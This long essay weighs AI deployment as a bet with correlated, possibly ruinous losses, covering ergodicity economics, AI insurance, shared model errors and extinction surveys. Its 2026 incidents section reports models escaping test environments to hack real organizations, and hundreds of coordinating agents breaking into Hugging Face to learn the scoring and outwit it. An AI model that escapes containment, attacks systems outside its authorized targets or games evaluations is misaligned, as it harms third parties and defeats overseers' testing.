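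Paul Samuelson had objected to maximizing growth decades earlier. After warning his colleague that repeating a bet does not make it safe, he extended the point to the logarithm of wealth in 1971 and, with Robert Merton, in 1974. In *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, Toda (2023) quotes the 1974 paper, where Merton and Samuelson describe the hope that the law of large numbers would make the mean logarithm an "asymptotically exact criterion for rational action", whatever the investor's utility function.

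The coin game shows why this hope fails. A bettor with the square-root scale who can choose her stake does best by staking half her wealth on every toss, however many tosses there are. A Kelly bettor, who stakes a quarter, has a 69 percent chance of finishing ahead of her after 100 tosses, and this chance approaches certainty as the game continues. But her expected utility after 100 tosses is 1.86 times its starting value, compared with 1.59 if she followed Kelly. She gives up typical growth for a small chance of becoming much richer, and on her own scale the exchange is worth it. More tosses make the growth rate easier to predict, but they also widen the range of possible final wealth.

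Toda derives the same result for an investor who divides her money between shares and a safe asset. If γ measures her risk aversion, the best share of her wealth to hold in the risky asset is:

Share in the risky asset = (expected return − safe return)/(γ × variance)

The length of the investment does not appear in the formula. The growth maximizer is the investor with a γ of 1, whose utility is the logarithm of wealth. If shares return 8 percent on average with a volatility of 20 percent and the safe asset returns 3 percent, she should borrow to hold 125 percent of her wealth in shares. A more cautious investor with a γ of 3 should hold about 42 percent, even if she plans to invest for a century.

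Doctor and colleagues add an example in which maximizing growth leads to an absurd choice. Someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes that each last three rounds. In the first, her wealth is certain to be divided by 1,000 every round, which leaves her with a small fraction of a cent. In the second, each round multiplies her wealth by 10 with a probability of 99.99 percent, and otherwise divides it by 10 to the power of 200,000. The second process would almost certainly leave her with $10 million. But the average change in the base-10 logarithm of her wealth is −3 per round for the first process and about −19 for the second, so a growth maximizer would choose the first.

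This example works because the process stops after three rounds. Over a million rounds, the second process would almost certainly produce the disastrous outcome about a hundred times, and its poor growth rate would describe what happened. The example also counts equally against maximizing expected utility with a logarithmic utility function, which would lead to the same choice. It is therefore better evidence against giving near-total losses almost unlimited weight than for the claim that expected utility always gives sensible answers.

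Two of the critics' other objections matter more for catastrophes. The first is that people care about how they live along the way, for example while raising children, as well as how much they have at the end. The second is that some outcomes, such as a death, are not quantities, so they have no growth rate.

### The dispute after 2020

Peters responded in the same journal with *Reply to: Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (2020), and a longer exchange began three years later. In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth optimization with "a new metaphysical justification". They argue that such approaches are always incompatible with expected utility theory, and that no general theory of decisions can exclude psychology. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), including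 Peters, reply that Ford and Kay wrongly take the theory to apply only where no measurable uncertainty remains. They maintain that uncertainty is large where the model operates, and point to experiments in which its predictions differ from those of expected utility. In their *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* (2024), Ford and Kay reject this reading of their paper and say that their criticism remains unanswered.

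Toda's finding that the two theories agree when γ is 1 seems to contradict Ford and Kay's claim that they are always incompatible. But even when γ is 1, the theories differ if growth is measured over an unlimited future. A one-time gift that doubles someone's wealth doesn't change her growth rate in the limit, so a strict growth maximizer would be indifferent to it, while an investor with logarithmic utility would value it.

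Toda's main complaint is that ergodicity economics has produced few testable predictions. He asks how much an investor who lives for three periods and earns an uncertain income should spend in each period under the theory, a problem that economists solve routinely. This is a serious gap. The label "pseudoscience" is harder to defend, since Toda himself accepts that the theory makes a testable prediction about portfolios, and experimenters have tested another of its predictions.

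Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, ran that test with 18 people in Copenhagen. Each participant came on two days and started each day with 1,000 Danish kroner (about $155). On one day, images on a screen added or subtracted fixed sums from her wealth. On the other, different images multiplied or divided it. After learning what each image did, she made 312 choices between pairs of gambles, each a 50–50 chance between two images. At the end of the day, the researchers applied ten random outcomes from her gambles to her wealth and paid her the result.

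If people maximize growth, their risk aversion should be 0 on the additive day and 1 on the multiplicative day. Meder and colleagues (2019) report most likely values of 0.15 and 1.15 in the preprint, and every participant was closer to the growth-maximizing pattern than to a constant level of risk aversion. The raw choices fit the theory less well. In the 25 choices per session where linear and logarithmic utility favored different options, participants chose the logarithmic option 72 percent of the time on the multiplicative day, as predicted. On the additive day they chose it 49 percent of the time, showing no clear preference for the linear option that the theory predicts.

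Doctor and colleagues, who discuss an early version of the study, object that participants received only the final payout, so an expected-utility analysis should apply to that payout rather than to each gamble in isolation. They also think the multiplicative choices were harder to work out, and people tend to avoid risks they find unclear. In *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022) report a second experiment, in which risk aversion rose as expected only when participants had to answer quickly.

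Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), including Peters, redesigned the first experiment to meet some of these criticisms. In *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, they displayed participants' wealth throughout, updated it after each of 160 decisions per session, and paid participants in proportion to their final wealth. They registered their analysis in advance, with a rule to stop once the evidence for one model was at least ten times as strong as for the other. They reached that threshold in favour of the growth model with 58 participants.

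This is good evidence that people take risks differently when gains and losses compound. The rival model in the test was one version of expected utility, in which each person has one level of risk aversion for every gamble in both sessions. Economists have known for decades that people violate expected utility, and many use other theories to describe behaviour. We can also infer little from the result about how people ought to choose, and even less about how a society should treat a risk of extinction.

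### A bet made once

Peters and Gell-Mann say that their methods are not designed for a bet that ends everything, such as a coin toss after which the player, who does not believe in an afterlife, drops dead. They give this as an example of a real one-shot gamble, a concept they consider ill-conceived in general because what happens in a bet usually affects what the bettor can do next.

Calculating the time average of a one-off bet shows why. Suppose the world's wealth grows steadily, and a single accident destroys nine-tenths of it before growth resumes at the old rate. In logarithmic terms, the accident lowers average annual growth by 2.3 percentage points over a century, by 0.02 points over ten thousand years, and not at all in the limit. A decision maker who cared only about long-run growth would be indifferent to it. Extinction, by contrast, makes the growth rate minus infinity. A bet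 with a 1 percent chance of extinction therefore has no single time average. It has one value in 99 percent of futures and another in the remaining 1 percent, so deciding whether to take it requires weighing those futures against one another, which the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

If the risk is repeated, a time average can be defined again, but it is useless for comparing policies. With a constant hazard, ruin eventually occurs, so long-run growth is minus infinity whether the hazard is one in two or one in a million. The growth criterion therefore cannot rank a safer policy above a more dangerous one, and treating ruin as an infinite loss has the same defect.

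Expected utility theory can represent an absorbing loss without the concept of ergodicity. Suppose a venture multiplies an investor's wealth by 1.2 with a probability of 99 percent and otherwise destroys all of it permanently. If she values each extra dollar equally, she will keep playing for as long as she can, although she has only a 36.6 percent chance of surviving 100 rounds. If her utility is the logarithm of wealth, she will not play at all. If she values extra dollars equally until her wealth has doubled, and not at all after that, she will play four rounds and stop, with a 96 percent chance of survival. Each choice follows from how she values gains compared with ruin, which ergodicity does not determine.

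Some writers have applied ergodicity to humanity's long-term future, as in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism*. In another discussion on the forum, Ford objects that wanting to avoid the paradoxes of expected value is not enough to justify basing ethical decisions on ergodicity economics, and that doing so needs a positive justification. Maximizing wealth over time might be a sensible aim for an investment fund, but it is much less clear that a society should judge a risk to everyone's life by its effect on long-run growth.

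The coin game is still useful for judging a policy of repeated large bets, because it shows that a rising expected value may come almost entirely from very unlikely outcomes. A developer that justifies a series of risky releases by their expected benefits should therefore also have to show the median outcome. For bets like the coin game, the developer could improve that outcome by staking less or by pooling gains and losses with others whose bets are independent, but neither remedy works against a fault that would spread worldwide from a single release.

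## Whether insurance or hedging can carry the risk

An investor who cannot diversify a risk away may still be able to pay someone else to take it. A homeowner with only one house cannot spread the risk of fire across many, but an insurer with thousands of policies can. Insurance transfers a loss to a company that promises to pay for it, while hedging offsets the loss with a trade that gains value when the loss occurs. Both work only if the insurer or the other party to the trade can still pay after the loss.

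### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers look for many separate exposures, losses they can estimate, and enough capital to survive the worst year. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance per year of an AI error that costs $10 million. An insurer that covers them all should expect 100 claims a year, costing $1 billion in total. It holds $1 billion of capital, and its investors want an extra 5 percent a year for putting that capital at risk, so it charges $1.05 billion in premiums, or $105,000 per customer. If the errors are independent, the chance that claims will exceed what it can pay is negligible. It could even pay a single extra claim of $500 million and still cover 155 ordinary ones.

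Suppose instead that all the companies use the same model, and the errors come from one fault that has a 1 percent chance of affecting them all at once. The expected cost is still $1 billion, but in a year when the fault occurs the cost is $100 billion, and the insurer can pay only about 2 percent of claims. To pay in full, it would need about $94 billion of capital. With the same 5 percent charge on capital, the premium would rise to about $571,000 per customer, almost six times the expected loss.

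According to *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims after a failure in a widely used model.

AI losses are also hard to estimate. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, assessed generative AI against nine criteria for insurability that Baruch Berliner of the reinsurer Swiss Re published in 1982. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts three criteria that AI failed, five that it strained and one that it passed. CSIS gives two different lists of the three failures, but both include the maximum possible loss and the insurer's ignorance of what its customers are doing. Claims also vary widely in size. An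 invented discount from Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while the AI developer Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

Insurers cover hurricanes, which also strike many customers at once. But *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) points out that a hurricane has an outside cause and that its damage rises with wind speed, which meteorologists can measure. An insurer can also limit how many policies it sells on one coast. Limiting exposure to one AI model is harder because customers in different countries and industries may all rely on it, often without the insurer's knowledge. There have also been too few AI catastrophes for actuaries to estimate tail dependence from them. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) suggests using cloud outages and similar failures instead.

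### Exclusions and specialist cover

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Berkley's wording would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS notes that a company could lose cover under this wording merely because someone suing it alleged that AI was involved. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion.

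The Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk that drafts policy forms for much of the US market, followed with standard exclusions in January 2026. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes form CG 40 47, which removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (including defamation) arising from generative AI. The narrower CG 40 48 leaves cover for physical harm in place, and CG 35 08 deals with product liability.

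Insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option to use it, and the article describes the rollout so far as limited. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, cites Aon's estimate that more than 90 percent of AI cover is still "silent", meaning that ordinary policies neither include nor exclude AI. It also reports that Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to insurers that exclusions would be a "backward step" and that the broker would advise clients to look elsewhere.

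Some insurers sell AI policies, but the limits are low. Munich Re and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offer up to $50 million, and Armilla up to $25 million. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Chubb has agreed to cover some AI risks but not "widespread" incidents, in which one model's failure affects many clients. If so, Chubb is excluding losses that it can't diversify across clients.

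### A $100 billion scenario

Insurance claims for AI losses are still small. In November 2026, Allianz Commercial estimated that the cases it was tracking could cost the whole industry around $100 million (IT-Online, *Reported AI losses understate true risk*, 2026). AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers, though they may be recording some AI losses under other headings, such as cybercrime.

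The best-known scenario is an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct losses. It comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), written by staff of AIUC, which sells AI insurance, and co-authors from insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* stresses that the scenario is not a forecast. AIUC and its co-authors think the risk of many simultaneous claims is low or manageable today, but expect it to grow quickly as companies come to depend on a few models. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies.

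The insurance industry could probably survive a loss of this size. Verisk's *Global insured catastrophe losses now expected to average $171 billion annually* puts insured losses from natural catastrophes at $477 billion in a year so bad that it has only a 1 percent chance of occurring. A reinsurer, which insures other insurers, could use much of the same capital to back both hurricane and AI policies, because the two disasters are unlikely to happen in the same year. A reinsurer with other business can therefore still diversify the risk of a fault shared by every AI customer, as long as that other business can support the losses.

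This comparison is somewhat too reassuring. Insurers charge premiums for hurricane risk, but they have mostly not priced the AI risk in their "silent" cover, which comes from policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. They may also stop offering cover long before they run out of money. The attacks of September 11, 2001 caused more than $40 billion of insured losses, and insurers restricted terrorism cover until governments agreed to share the risk.

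### Nondiversification traps

Insurers may refuse to cover a risk even when the industry has enough capital to share it. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2009) showed in *Nondiversification Traps in Catastrophe Insurance Markets* how this can happen when losses are heavy-tailed and insurers have limited liability. Insurers can each be worse off if only a few of them share such losses, even though they would all benefit if many did.

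In a simplified example, each insurer has $100 million of capital and covers a different region, where a $1 billion catastrophe has an independent 1 percent chance of striking each year. Insurers that join a pool divide all their losses equally.

| Insurers in the pool | Each one's share of a catastrophe | Annual chance of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | 1% |
| 2 | $500 million | 2% |
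| 5 | $200 million | 4.9% |
| 9 | $111 million | 8.6% |
| 10 | $100 million | 0.4% |
| 20 | $50 million | 0.1% |

In a pool of nine insurers, a disaster in any region bankrupts every member. In a pool of ten, each member can just afford its share of one disaster, so it takes two disasters in the same year to bankrupt them. All the insurers would prefer a pool of ten to working alone, but none wants to be the second to join. The victims would gain even from a pool of nine, which could pay them $900 million instead of $100 million, but the insurers decide whether to form it.

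A government or trade body can solve this problem by bringing in ten insurers at once, but no pool would be large enough if one AI model failed in every region.

### The nuclear precedent

Private insurers in the 1950s would not cover commercial nuclear power on their own, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 and has since extended the scheme to 2065. According to CSIS, each operator buys private insurance, all operators contribute to a second layer if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, and the federal government stands behind both. But the Act caps what the industry has to pay, and above the cap it only commits Congress to consider further compensation, without setting money aside.

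Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, modelled on the nuclear industry's. AIUC and its co-authors sketch a version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. CSIS prefers this layered design to the federal terrorism insurance scheme because developers and insurers would lose their own money first. Critics say the terrorism scheme works as a subsidy and encourages carelessness.

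The second layer works for nuclear power because an accident at one plant should leave the owners of the others able to pay. Split among roughly a hundred US reactors, a $20 billion bill would come to $200 million each. Five AI developers would each owe $4 billion, perhaps just as customers were abandoning their products or regulators were shutting them down. It would also be harder to establish whether an AI event qualified for payment, because a faulty model might be running in tens of thousands of businesses, whereas reactors stand at known sites under one regulator.

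A government can pay for losses that would bankrupt any insurer, because it can borrow now and tax people for decades. But this spreads the loss across the public, including people who had no say in the risk, and it works only if there is still an economy to tax.

### Losses beyond a company's assets

Without a backstop, the public may bear much of the loss anyway. Shareholders in a company with limited liability can lose only what they have invested. If a developer with $50 billion of assets causes $2 trillion of damage, it pays at most $50 billion, and victims and taxpayers bear the rest.

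This also weakens the developer's financial reasons for preventing the disaster. Suppose a $1 billion safeguard would reduce the probability of the disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The safeguard would save society $10 billion on average but save the shareholders only $250 million. Paying for it would therefore lower the company's expected profit, though the directors might still do so because they don't want to cause a disaster.

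Compulsory insurance for the full $2 trillion would correct this, since a well-informed insurer would cut the premium by about $10 billion if the developer adopted the safeguard. But no insurer could pay a claim that large, and insurers have limited liability too. If the law required $100 billion of cover, the safeguard would save the developer at most $750 million, which is still less than it costs.

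Contracts shift more of the loss to customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, with an exception for some intellectual property claims. A customer that pays $100,000 a year and loses $10 million because of a faulty model could recover $100,000 from OpenAI. If its insurer has excluded AI, the customer must cover the remaining $9.9 million itself.

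### Buying AI shares as a hedge

People who fear losing their income to AI could buy shares in companies that would profit from it. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this strategy. Chen is an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, but the paper states that AI generated it. He wrote the preface, the instructions and most of an appendix, and AI agents produced the rest.

In the model, a "singularity" is a sudden jump in AI productivity. In the main example, it raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the share that goes to ordinary investors, so their consumption falls by 25 percent. Dividends from AI companies more than triple. Because AI shares pay most when investors are poorer, investors bid up the price of these shares in advance. With a 1 percent annual chance of a singularity and no risk of extinction, AI shares cost 26.5 times their dividends, compared with 13.3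 times for other shares.

The hedge is incomplete because investors cannot buy founders' stakes, shares in private companies, or companies that do not exist yet. Their 25 percent loss is an assumption of the model and already includes the returns on whatever they own. The model therefore shows what people might pay for the hedge, not how much it would protect them. It is also weak evidence about actual share prices, which may be high simply because investors expect large profits.

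The AI-written part then argues that investors who cannot hedge may rationally want to block AI development even when its total benefits exceed its costs. Chen warns in the preface that this proposition is incorrect as written, because his instructions should have removed extinction risk from that part of the model. He says the proposition holds without that risk.

Government transfers could cover some of the risk that the market cannot. In a more extreme example, output grows tenfold while ordinary investors' consumption halves. A 30 percent tax on the AI owners' consumption would leave ordinary investors with 3.5 times their original consumption, even if 27 percent of the revenue were wasted. This works only if the government can still collect the tax.

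The risk of extinction makes AI shares less valuable as a hedge. If a fifth of singularities end in extinction, the shares' price falls from 26.5 to 20.5 times dividends, because they pay nothing in those cases. Other things being equal, someone more worried about extinction should therefore pay less for them.

### Shorting the market

The economist Tyler Cowen has argued that people who expect an AI catastrophe should short the market. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back more cheaply before returning them. On this view, people who warn of disaster without shorting the market either don't believe their own warnings or haven't thought them through.

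The argument has some force for a disaster that people survive. If AI caused a financial crash, a short seller would make money when she needed it most. But she has to be right about the timing as well as the danger. She could limit her loss by buying put options, which give her the right to sell at a fixed price, but these expire, so she would have to keep replacing them. If they cost 2 percent of her portfolio each year, they would consume about 26 percent of it over fifteen years.

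A hedger also has to be right about the kind of disaster. In Chen's model, total dividends rise by half in the outcome that investors fear, so someone who had shorted the whole market would probably lose money on the trade at the same time as she lost her other income.

Shorting works much worse as a bet on extinction. Suppose an investor shorts $100,000 of shares because she thinks there is a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years. She expects the shares to double otherwise. Nobody pays her if extinction comes without warning, and she loses $100,000 if it doesn't come. She could therefore be right about the probability and still have no reason to make the trade.

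The trade can pay only if the market falls before the end, while she still has time to use the money. Suppose shares lose half their value early enough in half of the extinction cases. Her average gain from those cases is 0.05 × $50,000 = $2,500, compared with an average loss of 0.9 × $100,000 = $90,000 from the cases without extinction. She might reasonably save less, or take out a long loan that she would never have to repay if the world ended. Either would let her spend more beforehand, but neither would compensate her afterwards. The absence of short positions is therefore weak evidence that people don't believe their own warnings.

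### Severe losses and ruin

Insurance or hedging can transfer part of a severe but survivable loss because there are still people to make and receive the payments. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarizes a study by Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen. Eling considers operational errors manageable for insurers if their causes are clear and the losses limited, but he thinks failures that hit many organizations at once are much harder to insure.

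For the largest losses, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes catastrophe bonds, government backstops and a mutual insurer owned by developers. Investors in a catastrophe bond hand over their money at the start, earn high interest, and lose some or all of their money if the specified disaster happens. This avoids the danger that an insurer will run out of funds before it pays. The proposals are meant for disasters ranging from the collapse of critical infrastructure to humans losing control of AI. A bond could help rebuild a power grid, but it could not compensate anyone if loss of control killed everyone.

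Insurers might still reduce the chance of ruin by requiring safeguards before they sell a policy, but the precedent from cyber insurance is discouraging. In a study that CSIS discusses, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, while their security requirements remained shallow and inconsistently enforced. Insurers also have no financial reason to charge for the risk of extinction, because they would never have to pay the claim. A premium could reflect the danger of a $100 billion accident and leave out extinction entirely. The insurer's conditions would then help prevent extinction only where precautions against the accident also do so.

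## Whether frontier AI deployment is this kind of bet

Diversification and insurance fail against a loss that hits everyone at once and leaves nobody able to recover. Whether deploying frontier AI risks such a loss depends on three properties that people often confuse. Failures are correlated if many systems fail at the same time or for the same reason. They are ruinous if society could not recover from them. A deployment is irreversible if nobody can withdraw the system before it does its damage.

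Each property can occur alone. A faulty update to a popular model could disrupt thousands of companies for a morning, but they would recover. A chatbot that publishes a patient's medical records does permanent harm, but only to that patient. Deployment here includes a developer's own use of a system before release, because the best-documented incidents of 2026 happened at that stage.

### Shared errors across models

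A company that buys AI from three developers may be less diversified than it thinks, because models from different developers often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard matched 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

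Two very accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a similarity score:

Similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64 percent of the questions and would pick the same wrong option on another 1.3 percent, so they would agree on 65.3 percent by chance. If they actually agree on 80 percent, their similarity score is (0.8 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. The full score also uses the probability each model gives each option. Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both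 question sets, and question difficulty explained little of the rise.

Shared errors matter for safety because developers increasingly use one model to check another. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer 1 percent of the time, and a second model that checks its answers misses 1 percent of the dangerous ones. If the two models' errors are independent, one answer in 10,000 is dangerous and gets through. If the checker has the same blind spots and misses 60 percent of the dangerous answers, 60 in 10,000 get through. Both teams found signs of this problem. Kim and colleagues' judge models overrated less accurate models because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. Goel and colleagues' nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy.

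Taking a majority vote of many models does not necessarily improve accuracy. If fifteen models were each right 75 percent of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 98 percent of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was right on only 84.3 percent of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

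Shared errors also limit the benefit of using several forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Earlier research found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula for a diversified portfolio, averaging three equally good forecasters reduces the typical error by 8 percent if their errors have a correlation of 0.77, and by 32 percent if the correlation is 0.2.

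Kim and colleagues illustrated the same limit with a simulated job market. Twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for a job. If the firms had chosen at random, 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have received no interview. When each firm ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent received none.

These figures probably overstate how far the models share real flaws. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuited to the job. Forecasters who all give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads will have identical errors after the toss, although none reasoned badly. If the official answer to an exam question is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and the benchmark will record a shared error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models were confidently wrong on some of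 the same science questions, and it lists flawed questions among the possible reasons. Better models make fewer real mistakes, so flawed questions account for a larger share of their errors, which could explain part of the link between accuracy and similarity.

None of these studies measured tail dependence. Models that misread the same legal question won't necessarily cause disasters on the same day. But the studies make it unreasonable to assume, without further evidence, that models from different developers fail independently. The assumption is even less reasonable for copies of a single model, since every copy has the same flaws.

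### What failed together in 2026

In July and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were different, but all three companies had used the same testing contractor, Irregular, which had left internet access open in test environments that should have been sealed off. A spokesperson called the three cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and declined to say whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

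This resembles the earlier example of a hundred ventures that rely on one component. Comparing the three companies' models would not have revealed the danger, because the shared fault was in the contractor's network. Developers test models partly to learn which ones are safe to release, so a contractor's mistake can weaken several companies' precautions at once.

After the first disclosures, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500, according to TheBlaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). But four of the six runs involved the same model in the same exercise, where the fictional target happened to share its name with a real company. In all four, the model carried on after coming across evidence that the company was real.

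In a separate incident, OpenAI's most serious, its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, they found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and to outwit it.

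At the rate in Anthropic's review, 1,200 independent runs would have a 5 percent chance of producing at least one breach. The comparison is rough because the models and tests were different, but it makes 700 separate coincidences very hard to believe. The agents must have shared a strong tendency to attack, influenced one another, or both. Both seem likely, since the agents ran on two related models, which would be a common cause, and exchanged messages, which would allow something like contagion.

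AzerNEWS's *Israeli cyber firm blamed for AI hacking breaches* supports a more reassuring reading of the Irregular cases. It summarizes an investigation by the US publication Effort, which blamed badly designed tests, not the models' own initiative. The evaluators had told the models they had no internet access and had not clearly defined which systems the models could target. The attacks stopped when engineers instructed the models not to attack real systems. This is good evidence against describing those incidents as a revolt by AI systems. But it doesn't weaken the evidence for a common cause, because one firm's ordinary mistakes still affected three leading developers. It also doesn't explain the Hugging Face breach, which Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* describes as "a different matter altogether".

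### How likely ruin is

In September 2026, AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest results, from answers collected in December 2024. The group asked researchers how likely future progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. Across three versions of the question, with 1,489 respondents, 51 percent gave a probability of at least 10 percent and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. In the 2023 survey, the median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent.

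The sample is large but not representative. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in six leading venues, and about 10 percent replied. It thinks researchers at frontier companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. These respondents might expect both larger benefits and larger dangers than their colleagues.

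A self-selected group can give very different answers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who came to a discussion of the subject at Harvard answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before the discussion began. Their mean answer was 50.5 percent. The difference from the researchers' 16.2 percent also reflects changes to the question and more than two years of progress in AI.

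Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked in what year machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, the answer was 2042, but it was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes how the 2023 survey framed its question about extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead author replies that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust its methods are. Even a perfectly conducted survey would only measure opinions about something that has never happened.

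Other estimates vary widely. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* cites a forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3 percent. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, puts the chance within a decade above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the odds of extinction to a coin toss in an interview that SMARTmania describes. Palisade Research, the non-profit that published the interview, says its interviewees are not a representative sample. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, calls 10 percent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but adds that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading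 AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 models from 33 developers. Such models share many errors, so their answers are far from 241 independent opinions. They may largely repeat what people have published on the subject, including earlier surveys.

Estimates of "catastrophe" are higher, but usually concern losses that society could survive. IDM reports that in a study by two research groups at MIT, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A loss of $100 billion would be terrible for those who bore it, but the world economy could absorb it.

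The risk of ruin from all future AI progress also differs from the risk from one deployment. If a total risk of 10 percent were split equally among 200 releases, each would have about a 1 in 1,900 chance of causing ruin. If it were split equally among only five of them, each of the five would have a 2.1 percent chance. The second pattern seems more plausible because ruin would probably require capabilities that most systems lack, but nobody knows in advance which five releases would carry the risk.

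### Why sceptics doubt extinction

Killing everyone is much harder than causing a disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the collapse of civilization would not by itself cause extinction, because people live in scattered places and some depend little on modern infrastructure. A process that destroyed the world's institutions would still need a way to reach the survivors. Vermeer (2025), in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, likewise argues that extinction would not be easy to cause.

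One can therefore split the estimate into two parts:

Chance of extinction = chance of an AI catastrophe × chance that nobody survives it

If the chance of a catastrophe is 20 percent and the chance that nobody survives it is 5 percent, the chance of extinction is 1 percent. Someone who gave the probability of the catastrophe as the probability of extinction would overstate the risk of extinction by a factor of twenty.

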